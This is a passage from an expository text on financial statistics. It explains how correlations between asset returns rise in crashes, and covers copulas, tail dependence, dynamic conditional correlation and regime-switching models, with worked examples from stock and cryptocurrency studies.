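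To see whether this would matter to an investor, Ang and Chen considered two assets, each with an expected return of 7% a year above the safe rate and a volatility of 15%, and an overall correlation of 0.50 between them. Under a normal distribution, their exceedance correlation for falls beyond one standard deviation is 0.18. If the true figure is 0.28, an investor who assumes normality holds too much in shares when correlations are high and too little when they are low. To compensate her for the mistake, she would need a little over one cent per dollar of wealth when correlations are high and about one cent when they are low, which is a large loss for a one-year investment. This fits Ang and Bekaert's finding that ignoring regimes is costlier when the investor can move into a safe asset, as she can here.

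### Is a normal distribution the right thing to reject?

Share returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so a test can easily reject normality even if the correlation between markets never changes. Suppose two markets always have a correlation of 0.50 and an average return of zero, and their volatility is 4% a month in nine months out of ten and 8% in the tenth. In the months when both lose more than 8%, the correlation is 0.32, whereas a normal distribution with the same overall volatility and correlation gives 0.13. A researcher could reject normality in this case and wrongly conclude that correlation rises in crashes. The correlation is higher than 0.13 because the months with large joint losses include both calm and volatile months, and losses in both markets are typically larger in the volatile ones.

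The same example gives 0.32 for joint gains of more than 8%. Changes in volatility that are unrelated to the market's direction raise the figures for falls and rises equally, so comparing the two is a better test than comparing falls with a normal distribution.

Hong, Tu and Zhou (2007), in *Asymmetries in Stock Returns*, developed a test that compares exceedance correlations for falls directly with those for rises, without assuming any particular distribution. Using US data from 1965 to 1999, they found strong evidence of asymmetry in portfolios sorted by company size and by recent returns. They found none in portfolios sorted by the ratio of accounting value to market price, although Ang and Chen had rejected normality for falls in every such portfolio.

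These two results are compatible, because a portfolio can depart from a normal distribution without having a detectable gap between its two sides. The newer test may also be too weak to find a gap that exists, and Wu (2015) argues from simulations in *Essays on Entropy-based Robust Inference with Applications in Finance and Economics* that it is. His own test compares the whole joint distribution of returns with a rotated version in which gains and losses swap places. It found asymmetry at the 5% level in two of the ten portfolios sorted by the accounting ratio, and at the 10% level in seven. Two out of ten is not much, and the test may pick up differences between gains and losses other than dependence. For instance, it could react to a portfolio that loses more in its worst weeks than it gains in its best ones, even if its link with the market is the same in both. Every portfolio in Ang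 and Chen's data had returns lopsided in this way.

Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman, in *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, avoided selecting extreme observations altogether. Their method works backwards from the losses on a portfolio. Suppose that each of two markets loses at least 10% in its worst one month in a hundred. If returns were normal with an average of zero and a correlation of 0.50, a portfolio split evenly between the markets would lose at least 8.7% in its own worst one month in a hundred. If the portfolio actually loses 9%, the correlation that accounts for this is

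(9² − ¼ × 10² − ¼ × 10²) / (½ × 10 × 10) = 0.62.

A researcher can repeat the calculation for more and less extreme losses and see whether the implied correlation changes. Campbell and colleagues found that it was significantly higher for extreme returns in international share markets. This approach avoids the selection bias of the earlier studies, so that bias is less likely to explain the whole pattern. The measure also suits risk managers, who care mainly about the loss on the portfolio. To show an asymmetry, however, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation for large gains and find a lower correlation.

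### Could volatility still explain the gap?

In the example above, high volatility was equally likely to come with gains and losses. Real markets are usually more volatile when prices fall, so volatility could raise the correlation for falls more than for rises. The most direct check would be to divide each return by the volatility that a model forecast for that day or month, and then recalculate the exceedance correlations. If the gap between falls and rises disappeared, volatility would be the likely cause.

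Longin and Solnik, like Ang and Chen, tested whether models of changing volatility can produce the gap between correlations in falling and rising markets. Longin and Solnik simulated a model in which volatility depends on recent returns and the correlation is constant. With parameters that matched their data, the correlation between extreme returns went to zero in the simulation, but the correlation between large losses in the real data did not.

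Ang and Chen tried a more flexible model, in which a fall in prices raises both volatility and the covariance between the portfolio and the market. It produced an asymmetry in the wrong direction, with higher correlations for rises than for falls, because investors in the model demand a higher expected return when risk goes up. A fall therefore makes returns more volatile but also higher on average, which leads to more joint gains. The models that came closest to the data had separate regimes with different average returns, volatilities and correlations, but even these left some of the asymmetry unexplained.

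Although the volatility model produced the opposite asymmetry, Ang and Chen could reject it for only six of the 28 portfolios they tried it on, whereas they could reject the normal distribution for all 28. So their test easily detects that returns aren't normal but is poor at choosing between more realistic models. These results count against two explanations based on volatility, but a different volatility model might still account for much of the gap.

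The stock market samples used by Longin and Solnik, Ang and Chen, and Hong and colleagues all end before 2000, so they don't include the 2008 crisis.

### Recent evidence from cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrencies crash often enough to provide many extreme observations in a few years. Mallela and Leonelli (2026), in *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart*, studied daily returns on the 13 largest cryptocurrencies from late 2021 to 2025, divided into 89 overlapping windows. For each window, they estimated one network for joint crashes and another for joint rallies. Two coins are connected if their extreme returns remain related after accounting for all the other coins. This removes links that exist only because both coins follow a third, such as Bitcoin.

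In the crash network, nearly every pair of coins was connected, and this hardly changed over the period. The rally network lost connections over time, and coins with similar uses began to form separate groups. The difference between falls and rises was therefore smaller earlier in the period. Mallela and Leonelli think this may be why earlier studies of cryptocurrencies disagree, with some finding stronger dependence in crashes and others in rallies. If the asymmetry changes over time, studies of different periods can correctly reach opposite results.

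They also estimate that standard risk models understate the probability of a market-wide crash by a factor of about eight. If so, spreading money over several coins protects an investor much less than the correlations on ordinary days suggest. The evidence covers only about four years of one young market, and because the windows overlap, they contain far less information than 89 separate samples would. Shares may not behave the same way. But the changes over such a short period are a reason to doubt that the gap Longin and Solnik measured over 38 years was the same size throughout.

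## How can weakly correlated risks still fail together?

Two risks can be dependent even when their correlation is zero, as the first section showed. If they are linked mainly in their worst few outcomes, they can often fail together despite a low correlation.

Suppose an investment fund's monthly returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero. The manager of a second fund tosses a coin each month to decide whether to copy the first fund's positions or take the opposite ones, so its returns follow the same bell curve. The correlation between the funds is zero, because the months when they move together offset the months when they move in opposite directions. But when the first fund has one of its worst 1% of months, there is a 50% chance that the second does too, compared with 1% if the funds were independent.

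So a pair of risks can match an independent pair in both its individual distributions and its correlation, and still fail together fifty times as often. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann warned risk managers about such pitfalls in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, which first circulated in 1999. They accept correlation as a natural measure of dependence for normal distributions and a family of similar ones. For other cases, they think risk managers need a broader understanding of dependence, which they describe with copulas.

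### Separating the link from the risks

A copula describes how two quantities are linked, separately from how each behaves by itself. For two assets, it uses the rank of each return, which is the share of that asset's returns that are no higher. A 2% fall in a utility share and a 12% fall in a cryptocurrency might both have a rank of 0.01, because each is on the edge of that asset's worst 1% of days. If returns vary continuously, every asset's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the only information left is how the two assets' ranks pair up.

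The copula C(u, v) is the probability that the first rank is at most u and the second is at most v. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, guarantees that every joint distribution can be written in terms of a copula:

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

F(x) is the probability that the first return is at most x, G(y) is the probability that the second is at most y, and H(x, y) is the probability of both. If F and G are continuous, only one copula links them to H. Conversely, any copula combined with any two separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution. *Tails of Copulas* explains that a copula lets an analyst split a joint distribution into the separate distributions and the dependence between them. The analyst can then change either part and keep the other.

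The probability that both assets are in their worst 1% is C(0.01, 0.01). It is 0.01% if they are independent, 1% if they always have the same rank and zero if their ranks are always opposite. For the two funds, it is 0.5%. These probabilities stay the same if we measure returns on a different scale that keeps them in the same order. The correlation can change, however, and a few very large returns can dominate it.

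### Dependence at the extremes

Dividing C(q, q) by q gives the probability that one asset is in its worst fraction q, given that the other is. Lower tail dependence is the limit of this probability as q shrinks:

λ_L = lim C(q, q)/q as q → 0.

Upper tail dependence is the same thing for joint gains:

λ_U = lim [1 − 2q + C(q, q)]/(1 − q) as q → 1.

Statisticians call the pair asymptotically independent if the limit is zero and asymptotically dependent if it is positive. In the dependent case, some fixed share of one asset's worst losses will coincide with the other's, however extreme those losses are.

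The Gaussian copula describes the dependence between two jointly normal quantities. Its only parameter is their correlation ρ, and both its tail coefficients are zero whenever ρ is between −1 and 1. Paul Embrechts, in slides for RiskLab, a research group at ETH Zurich, credits this result to the statistician Masaaki Sibuya.

For example, suppose ρ is 0.5 and one quantity falls z standard deviations below its average. The other then falls half as far on average, and its standard deviation around that figure is 0.87 times its usual one. To match the first, it has to fall a further 0.5z, which is 0.58z of these smaller standard deviations. That is 1.3 of them at the edge of the worst 1%, where z is 2.33, and 1.8 at the edge of the worst 0.1%. The extra fall needed keeps growing with z, so the probability of it happening falls to zero. A higher ρ slows the decline but can't stop it. Before 2008,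 banks widely used the Gaussian copula to price securities backed by pools of loans.

The t copula comes from Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but produces more extreme values. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how many more: the lower ν is, the more common the extremes. Both tail coefficients of the t copula equal

λ = 2 t_{ν+1}(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]),

where t_{ν+1} is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For the Gaussian copula, the number of standard deviations needed was z√[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]. Here the same square root appears, but the growing z has given way to the fixed number √(ν + 1). As one quantity falls further, the other's standard deviation grows in proportion, so matching the fall stops getting harder.

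For a t copula with ν = 4 degrees of freedom and correlation ρ = 0.5, the tail dependence coefficient λ is 0.25. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0, λ is still about 0.08. So when one of two uncorrelated risks has an extreme loss, the other does too about 8% of the time, and this share doesn't fall toward zero as the threshold for an extreme loss rises. With ν = 10 and ρ = 0, λ is below 0.01. As ν increases further, the t copula approaches the Gaussian copula.

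### Why the t copula links uncorrelated risks

Demarta and McNeil, in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, start from the fact that a t distribution is a mixture of normal ones. Two t-distributed returns can be written as

X = S Z₁ and Y = S Z₂,

where Z₁ and Z₂ follow bell curves with correlation ρ, and S is a positive random number that scales both. S acts like the level of turbulence in the market. When it is large, both returns swing widely, though not necessarily in the same direction.

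Suppose ρ = 0 and ν = 4. Once S is known, the two returns are independent, much like the two companies in the first section once we knew whether it was a crisis year. Each asset's worst 1% of returns are those below −3.75. When S is 1, close to its typical value, an asset falls that far about once in 11,000 times. When S is 3, it does so more than 10% of the time. S exceeds 3 only about 2% of the time, but about 70% of the cases where both assets have a worst-1% return happen then.

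The table shows how often two assets are both in their worst 5%, 1% and 0.1% under different copulas. Both t copulas have ν = 4. The independence column also applies to the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.

| Both assets in their worst | Independent | t copula, ρ = 0 | Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | t copula, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.64% | 1.22% | 1.69% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.095% | 0.129% | 0.288% |
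| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0081% | 0.0054% | 0.0263% |

With ρ = 0.5, the t copula gives joint losses only about 1.4 times as often as the Gaussian copula at the 5% level, but almost five times as often at the 0.1% level. Joint losses are rarer for the uncorrelated t pair than for the Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.5 at the 5% and 1% levels, but more common at the 0.1% level. A more correlated pair can therefore be less likely to suffer extreme losses together.

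These figures depend only on the copula, so they stay the same if each asset's own returns follow a bell curve. In that case, the first two columns of probabilities describe two pairs of assets with the same individual distributions and zero correlation. Yet joint losses at the 0.1% level occur 81 times as often in one pair as in the other. With 250 trading days a year, they occur about once every 49 years instead of once every 4,000.

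The Gaussian column also shows that asymptotic independence is much weaker than independence. At the 0.1% level, a Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.5 has joint losses 54 times as often as an independent pair. When the threshold moves from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%, joint losses become 100 times rarer under independence, about 24 times rarer under the Gaussian copula and about 11 times rarer under the t copula with the same ρ. A zero tail coefficient describes the limit as the threshold becomes ever more extreme, but gives an investor very little information about the risk at the levels that matter in an ordinary lifetime.

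Assets with a shared scale tend to have large moves at the same time, but not necessarily in the same direction. With ρ = 0, if one asset has a loss in its worst 1%, the other has about a 9.5% chance of such a loss and the same chance of a gain in its best 1%. Raising ρ above 0 makes joint losses and joint gains more common than opposite moves, but under the t copula, joint losses are always as likely as equally extreme joint gains. It can't describe the stock markets of the previous section, where falls were more closely linked than rises.

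### Copulas that link losses more than gains

The Clayton copula handles this asymmetry in a simple way. Its formula is

C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ),

where a larger θ means a stronger link. Setting both u and v to q and dividing by q gives (2 − q^θ)^(−1/θ). As q shrinks, q^θ vanishes and leaves

λ_L = 2^(−1/θ).

This is 0.25 for θ = 0.5 and 0.84 for θ = 4. Upper tail dependence is zero for every θ.

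A Clayton copula with a θ of 0.5 describes a weak dependence by ordinary standards. If we pick two days at random, the better day for one asset is also the better day for the other only 60% of the time, compared with 50% under independence. But when one asset has one of its worst 1% of days, the other does too about 28% of the time. A Gaussian copula with the same 60% agreement (ρ = 0.31) gives about 6%. For the best 1% of days, the Clayton figure is only 1.5%, close to the 1% expected under independence.

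The choice between a t copula and a Clayton copula may matter less for very large losses than for the rest of the distribution. Demarta and McNeil studied pairs of variables linked by a t copula, given that both fall below a threshold, and kept lowering that threshold. In the limit, a Clayton copula approximates the dependence between the two variables well enough for practical purposes.

Symmetric copulas sometimes fit better than asymmetric ones. In *Economic uncertainty and exchange rates linkage revisited*, Nefzi and Abid (2025) compared several copulas for how the currencies of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa each moved with a daily index of economic uncertainty based on Twitter messages, using data from 2011 to mid-2020. Symmetric copulas fitted best for the Indian, Russian and South African currencies, while the Brazilian and Chinese currencies showed growing tail dependence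 with uncertainty. The study covers the link between a currency and an index, not between two investments, but it suggests that researchers should test for asymmetry rather than assume it.

### Are stock markets dependent in the limit?

Whether the coefficient is positive or zero matters most when estimating the chance of a crash worse than any on record. Most early applications of extreme value theory to joint losses assumed it was positive. Poon, Rockinger and Tawn argued in *New Extreme-Value Dependence Measures and Finance Applications* (2001) that this assumption exaggerates the risk if the markets are asymptotically independent.

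They used daily returns from December 1968 to May 2000 on the main share indices of the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. They converted the returns to a common scale based on ranks to remove differences between the indices' individual distributions. They tested each pair for asymptotic independence and estimated a tail coefficient only for pairs that failed this test. For the others, they used a second measure of how strongly the extremes are associated even though the tail coefficient is zero.

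Most pairs of markets were asymptotically independent. For the American and British markets, the number of days on which both passed a threshold fell quickly as the threshold became more extreme. France and Germany were an exception, as their extreme moves kept coinciding. Poon and colleagues also found that dependence was usually stronger for losses than for gains, which agrees with Longin and Solnik.

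This criticism applies to Longin and Solnik's model, which allows only complete independence or dependence that persists in the limit. If the true coefficient is zero, their fitted model would overestimate the chance of joint crashes larger than those on record. Their comparison of falls with rises is less vulnerable because it does not require extending the model to such crashes.

Poon and colleagues also adjusted returns for volatility, using a model that forecasts each day's volatility and lets market falls affect it differently from rises. Much, but not all, of the dependence between extreme returns then disappeared. This is what one would expect if most joint extremes occur because volatility rises in several markets at once. The remaining dependence needs another explanation or a better model of volatility.

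*Extreme Value Dependence in Financial Markets* (2004), a later article by the same researchers, uses returns on five major indices to argue that traditional measures of dependence can lead investors to misjudge a portfolio's risk. Some economists still find asymptotic independence hard to believe because financial markets have become so closely connected.

Data are unlikely to settle the matter, because the two sides disagree most about events that almost never happen. Under both a t copula with ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5 and a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.72, when one market is in its worst 1% of days, the other is too about 29% of the time. At the 0.1% level, the figures are 26% for the t copula and 18% for the Gaussian. Over 31 years, or about 8,000 trading days, the average number of days when both markets have losses this severe is about 2.1 under the t copula and 1.4 under the Gaussian, a difference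 too small for any test to detect reliably.

For days so bad that each market has one only every 40 years, the figures are 26% and 11%. For one-in-a-million days, they are 25% and 5%. A researcher could distinguish these two particular copulas using ordinary days, when the Gaussian pair is more closely linked. But ordinary days can't show which pattern real markets follow beyond the range of the data. *Estimating the tail dependence coefficient* (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005) compares many ways of estimating the limit, all of which have weaknesses.

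For most investors, the probability at levels they can observe is more useful than the limit. *Tail dependence coefficients*, a documentation page for the statistical software library OpenTURNS, similarly distinguishes the limit from the function that leads to it. An investor preparing for the worst month in a decade can estimate C(q, q)/q at that level with tolerable accuracy without taking a side in the dispute. An insurer preparing for something much rarer has to choose, and would be wise to calculate the risk both ways.

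### Does a more flexible copula give better forecasts?

The cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum often crash together, which makes them a demanding test for forecasts of joint losses. In *Modeling Joint Tail Risk and Dependence for Cryptocurrencies via a Copula-Based Semiparametric Framework*, Chen, Koike and Lin (2026) forecast the two coins' joint losses for each of the 2,039 days from January 2020 to July 2025. For each day, they used the previous 730 days to estimate two things: the loss threshold that each coin should cross 1% of the time, and the probability that both coins would cross their own loss threshold that day.

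They compared the Clayton copula with a more flexible one called BB1, which can have both lower and upper tail dependence:

λ_L = 2^(−1/(δθ)) and λ_U = 2 − 2^(1/δ).

BB1's extra parameter, δ, is at least 1, and BB1 becomes the Clayton copula when δ equals 1. Chen and colleagues combined each copula with four models of the coins' separate risks. They also tested two standard models with changing volatility and correlation, one with normal shocks and one with t-distributed shocks. Some other models let the copula itself switch between regimes.

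The BB1 estimates of both tail coefficients were around 0.7 to 0.8 in 2020 and 2021, then fell towards zero in 2022 and 2023. From 2023 onwards, lower tail dependence was generally higher than upper tail dependence, so the coins were more prone to crash together than to boom together. The low estimates are surprising because the collapses of Terra-Luna and the exchange FTX caused major disruption in the cryptocurrency market in 2022. But each estimate is calculated from two years of data as if the copula were fixed throughout, so it is a poor guide to how closely the coins were linked on any particular day.

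With the copula models, Bitcoin and Ethereum crossed their thresholds together on 13 or 14 days, depending on how each coin's risk was modeled. If the two risks were independent, this would have happened on 0.2 days on average. On roughly seven in ten of the days when Bitcoin crossed its threshold, Ethereum did too.

The Clayton copula predicted the frequency of joint losses slightly better than BB1 with all four models of the separate risks. Its average predictions ranged from 0.56% to 0.66% of days, compared with 0.46% to 0.58% for BB1, while the actual figure was 0.64% or 0.69%. On a score that judges each day's forecast, Clayton did better with three of the four models and nearly tied with BB1 on the fourth. So BB1's added flexibility did not reliably improve the forecasts, even though it could describe the asymmetry in the later data in more detail.

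These differences between the copulas are too small to show that Clayton is better. With only 13 joint losses, chance could easily shift the observed frequency by 0.18 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the typical gap between the two sets of predictions. A more flexible model also has an extra parameter to estimate from the same few extreme days, which can make its forecasts worse even when it is closer to the truth.

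The two standard models did worse than all eight copula models. The one with normal shocks predicted joint losses on 0.45% of days, but they occurred on 1.18%, partly because each coin crossed the threshold this model set for it on about 1.7% of days instead of 1%. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive, since the models were forecasting somewhat different events. But even when one coin had crossed its threshold, the other did so about 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 45% the model implied.

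Chen and colleagues also tested one of their Clayton models on 200 simulated samples of 1,000 days each, whose true probabilities they knew. Its estimates of the separate loss thresholds were off by 9% to 10% on average. Its estimates of the probability of a joint loss were off by 36% and were usually too high. The simulated returns had t-distributed shocks, which a Clayton copula doesn't match, just as any simple copula probably doesn't match real data.

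## How can dependence that changes over time be modelled?

The simplest way to follow a changing correlation is to recalculate it every day from, say, the last 100 days of returns. This gives a return from 100 days ago the same weight as yesterday's, and a return from 101 days ago no weight. Two main families of models improve on this. In one, the correlation drifts a little each day in response to the latest returns. In the other, it jumps between a few fixed levels, one for each regime, and the analyst has to infer which regime prevails.

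### Correlations that drift

The best-known drifting model comes from Engle (2002), in *Dynamic Conditional Correlation*. It starts by removing the changes in each asset's volatility. The return on day t is

r_t = √h_t × ε_t,

where h_t is the variance to expect given past returns, and ε_t is the standardised return, or the number of standard deviations by which the asset moved. The expected variance comes from a GARCH model, a standard formula in which large moves raise the volatility expected for the following days. For example, one of the assets in Engle's simulations follows

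h_t = 0.01 + 0.05 r²_{t−1} + 0.94 h_{t−1}.

The correlation between two returns, given everything known the day before, is the expected product of their standardised returns. The model tracks these products for every pair of assets in a matrix Q:

Q_t = (1 − a − b) Q̄ + a ε_{t−1}ε′_{t−1} + b Q_{t−1}.

Q̄ holds the average correlations over the whole sample, and ε_{t−1}ε′_{t−1} holds the products of yesterday's standardised returns. The parameter a sets how strongly the estimate reacts to yesterday's returns, and b sets how much of the previous estimate carries over. The remaining weight pulls the estimate back towards the long-run average. The diagonal entries of Q drift away from 1, so the last step rescales it into a proper correlation matrix:

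ρ_t = q₁₂,t / √(q₁₁,t × q₂₂,t).

Engle estimated an a of 0.039 and a b of 0.942 from ten years of daily returns on two American share indices, the Dow Jones and the Nasdaq. Suppose two assets with these parameters have a correlation of 0.50, equal to its long-run average, and both fall by three standard deviations on the same day. Then q₁₂ becomes 0.019 × 0.50 + 0.039 × 9 + 0.942 × 0.50 = 0.83, and both diagonal entries become 1.31. The correlation for the next day is 0.83/1.31, or 0.63. If both had fallen by only one standard deviation, it would be 0.52. Under the model, half of the disturbance to Q should fade within about 36 trading days, since a + b = 0.981 and 0.981³⁶ ≈ 0.5.

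A joint rise of three standard deviations would also have produced 0.63, because two gains have the same product as two equally large losses. In this basic form, the correlation therefore reacts equally to crashes and booms.

The model also adapts only partly to a permanent change. If the true correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 and stayed there while Q̄ remained at 0.50, the estimate would make half of its eventual rise in about 12 trading days. It would settle near 0.70, because the model would keep pulling it towards the old average.

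The method's great advantage is that it works for many assets. An analyst first fits a volatility model to each asset separately, and then estimates just a and b, however many assets there are. *Theoretical and Empirical properties of Dynamic Conditional Correlation Multivariate GARCH* (Engle and Sheppard, 2001) applied the model to as many as 100 assets, which have 4,950 correlations between them. The drawback is that all pairs share the same a and b. When Engle fitted seven pairs of assets one at a time, his estimates of a ranged from 0.030 to 0.099, so some pairs reacted about three times as strongly as others.

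Engle tested the model on simulated data, where he knew the true correlation. In four of six settings, it had the smallest average error of the eight methods he compared. When the true correlation swung smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9 every 200 days, its average error was 0.14, compared with 0.30 for a 100-day moving average. Always guessing 0.50 would have given an average error of 0.25, so the moving average was worse than a constant guess. When the cycle took only 20 days, the error of Engle's model was 0.23, barely better than the constant guess. The model can follow changes that last for months, but it mostly misses those that last a week or two.

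Real data were harder to model. Engle ran 28 checks of each method on actual returns. A correct model should fail one or two by chance, but his model failed 12 and its competitors failed between 10 and 21. He concluded that real data are more complicated than any of these models.

### Correlations that jump

A Markov-switching model assumes a small number of hidden regimes, each with its own average returns, volatilities and correlation matrix. Each month, the market either stays in its regime or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current regime. In Ang and Bekaert's model of American and British shares, the bear regime has an 85.5% chance of continuing for another month and the normal regime has a 98.0% chance. A regime that continues with probability p lasts 1/(1 − p) months on average, so the normal regime lasts about 50 months on average.

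Analysts can't directly observe whether the market is in a calm or a crisis regime, so they estimate the probability of each from returns. They use a Bayesian filter, which multiplies the odds of a crisis by how many times as likely the latest returns are in a crisis as in a calm period.

Suppose that the probability of being in a crisis is 5%, and that a large loss in both markets is ten times likelier in a crisis. After one such loss, the probability becomes

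(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 34%.

A second joint loss multiplies the odds by ten again and raises the probability to 84%. This assumes the regime did not change between the two losses. With Ang and Bekaert's transition probabilities, the 34% falls to 31% by the start of the next month, and the second loss raises it to 82%.

The investor therefore takes the first loss while she still thinks a crisis is unlikely. After it, the odds are still about two to one that she is in the normal regime, so selling at once would usually be a mistake. After the second loss, she can be fairly confident that she is in a bear regime, but by Ang and Bekaert's estimates about 27% of bear regimes last no more than two months.

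Other information may give an earlier warning. Ang and Bekaert also estimated a version in which the transition probabilities depend on the American short-term interest rate. They found that a move from the normal regime to the volatile one was more likely when the rate was higher, and they rejected constant transition probabilities at the 1% level. An investor who uses this version can become more cautious before any losses occur, although a 2% monthly risk of entering the volatile regime is still small even if it doubles or triples.

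### What is it worth to know the regime?

Ang and Bekaert also fitted a model with German shares. The correlations differ between the regimes, but not by the same amount for each pair:

| Markets | Normal regime | Bear regime | Chance of a gap this large if the true correlation never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 0.41 | 0.60 | 6% |
| United States and Germany | 0.26 | 0.45 | 17% |
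| Britain and Germany | 0.43 | 0.45 | 82% |

A joint test of all three gaps gives 23%, so the evidence for changing correlations is as weak here as in the two-country model.

They then calculated how much money an investor would need as compensation for ignoring the regimes. An investor with a one-year horizon and moderate risk aversion who holds only shares from the three countries would need 0.14 cents per dollar of wealth if the year begins in the bear regime and 0.05 cents if it begins in the normal one. If she can also hold a safe asset that pays 5% a year, she would need 1.04 and 1.16 cents respectively.

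The safe asset matters because the best response to a crisis is to hold fewer shares. An investor choosing between American shares, British shares and the safe asset does best in the normal regime by borrowing to invest 128% of their wealth in shares. In the bear regime, the best share holding falls to 38% of wealth. Ang and Bekaert assumed equal average returns in both regimes for this calculation, so the whole shift comes from higher volatility and correlation.

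These costs are probably overstated, because the calculations assume that the investor always knows the current regime. An investor who had to infer it would adjust later and less. A better test is whether a regime-switching model helps with data not used to estimate it. Ang and Bekaert (2004), in *How Regimes Affect Asset Allocation*, found that a regime-switching strategy beat fixed strategies in such a test, even for portfolios of shares alone, where they thought regimes were difficult to exploit.

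### Regimes that differ in more than correlation

In simulations, Ang and Bekaert's regime model reproduced much of the gap between joint falls and joint rises in American and British returns. A normal distribution and a GARCH model that reacts more strongly to falls did not, which agrees with Ang and Chen's results for American portfolios.

That success depends on the bear regime having lower average returns, which the data only weakly support. The estimated average for American shares is −1.3% a month in the bear regime and +1.3% in the normal one, but a joint test for both countries can't reject equal averages across the regimes at the 5% level. If the averages are equal, returns in both regimes are symmetric around the same point, and the model makes joint crashes and joint booms equally likely. So the version Ang and Bekaert preferred for portfolio calculations can't explain the asymmetry.

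A mixture of normal regimes also has no tail dependence, because the most extreme losses nearly all come from the most volatile regime, where returns are still normal. Garcia and Tsafack (2009) addressed both problems in *Dependence Structure and Extreme Comovements in International Equity and Bond Markets* by giving each regime its own copula. One copula is normal and symmetric, and the other allows dependence to differ between losses and gains. They found strong dependence between different countries' shares, and between their bonds, in both regimes but especially in the asymmetric one. Shares and bonds were only weakly dependent, even within one country. An investor worried about joint crashes would therefore gain more from mixing shares with bonds than from adding another country's shares.

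### Following 100 stocks at once

A regime model becomes unwieldy with many assets, since 100 stocks would need 4,950 correlations for every regime. In *Spectral Dynamics and Regularization for High-Dimensional Copulas*, Gubbels and Lucas (2026) avoid this by letting only a few features of the correlation matrix change. They studied daily returns from 2015 to 2024 on 100 stocks from ten European countries and ten industries.

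Gubbels and Lucas split the stocks' movements into 100 uncorrelated patterns. The eigenvalue of a pattern is the variance of the movements along it. In the largest pattern, all the stocks move in the same direction by similar amounts. The second mainly separates industries, with banks, energy and basic materials on one side and property, health care and utilities on the other. They let the eigenvalues of these two patterns change over time and kept the other 98 fixed.

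The model is score-driven, meaning that after each day it moves the eigenvalues in the direction that would have made that day's returns more probable. If all the patterns are unusually large on the same day, the model treats this mostly as general turbulence. The first eigenvalue rises sharply only when the market-wide pattern grows relative to the others. In Engle's model, by contrast, a single day of extreme returns can change the correlation greatly.

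In normal times, the market-wide pattern accounted for about 30% of total variance. Its share rose to as much as 70% in the worst periods, and the average correlation between stocks, normally 0.30, peaked at 0.65. The three clearest episodes were the market turmoil of 2015, the Brexit vote of 2016 and the Covid crash of 2020. These figures come from returns adjusted for each stock's own volatility, but larger shocks to the whole market could still produce them even if the links between companies did not tighten.

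Gubbels and Lucas estimated the models on the first half of the data and tested them on the second. The table gives each model's log-likelihood in the second half, which is higher when the model assigned more probability to the returns that occurred.

| Copula | Fixed dependence | Changing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26,769 | 27,882 |
| t | 29,529 | 29,725 |
| Skewed t, which can link losses more than gains | 29,549 | 29,752 |

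Letting dependence change improved the forecasts for every copula. For the skewed t copula, the gain of 203 points over about 1,200 days means the version with changing dependence gave the actual returns about 18% more probability density on a typical day. But a t copula with fixed dependence did far better than a normal copula with changing dependence. The t copula already allows for days when all stocks swing widely together, which may explain why changing correlations add so little to it.

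Better estimates of the fixed part of the matrix also mattered more than tracking its changes. Estimating 4,950 correlations from five years of data produces large errors, and shrinkage, a standard correction for them, added about 1,000 points. Gubbels and Lucas chose companies that were large at the end of the period and had traded throughout, so the data exclude any that failed during it.

### How differently do the models react?

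The next table shows how Engle's model and the two-regime model respond to joint losses. For Engle's model, each loss is a day when both assets fall by three standard deviations. For the two-regime model, each is a month with a joint loss that is ten times as likely in the crisis regime as in the other. The two-regime model uses Ang and Bekaert's estimates of the correlations and volatilities of American and British shares.

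| | Before | After one joint loss | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engle's model: correlation | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Regime model: probability of crisis | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| Regime model: correlation | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Regime model: monthly volatility of American shares | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |

The correlation in the regime model can hardly rise above 0.61, the highest value in any of its regimes. Engle's model has no such ceiling, so it can respond to a crisis worse than any before it. But after the crisis, its correlation gradually returns to the long-run average, and the model keeps no separate estimates for crises. The regime model does, so after two bad months it can use the volatility and correlation estimated from earlier crises. This is an advantage if the new crisis resembles the old ones.

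It is hard to say whether drifting or regime models forecast better, because Engle's simulations, Ang and Bekaert's portfolio test and the European stock data cover different assets and periods and use different measures of success. A risk manager with daily data on hundreds of assets will probably find a drifting model more practical. Someone planning for the next crisis needs a regime model, which describes crises explicitly.

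### How far can regimes be trusted?

The number of regimes is hard to establish. If the market had only one regime, the parameters of a second would have no true values, so the usual statistical thresholds for comparing models would not apply. Ang and Bekaert assumed two. They checked whether Britain needed regimes of its own and found that British and American regimes always coincided. But adding Germany to the model raised the bear regime's share of months from 12% to about 25%, and shortened the normal regime's average length from 51 months to about 18. The same month can therefore count as a crisis in one model and as normal in the other.

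Regimes also look clearer in hindsight. In the filter example, the investor puts the probability of a crisis at 34% after the first loss. After the second loss, the probability that the first month was already part of a crisis is 84%. A chart that uses the whole record to date past crises will therefore make them look easier to recognise than they were at the time. The names given to regimes can also mislead. Ang and Bekaert call their volatile regime a bear market, but they found no strong evidence that volatile periods coincide with falling prices.

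The most serious limitation is that a model can't estimate a regime that never occurred in its data. Even for a regime that did occur, the estimates can be rough. Ang and Bekaert estimate a bear-market correlation of 0.61 with a standard error of 0.10, about what 40 months of data would give, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. If the data include no months from a worse regime, any value for that regime's correlation fits them equally well.

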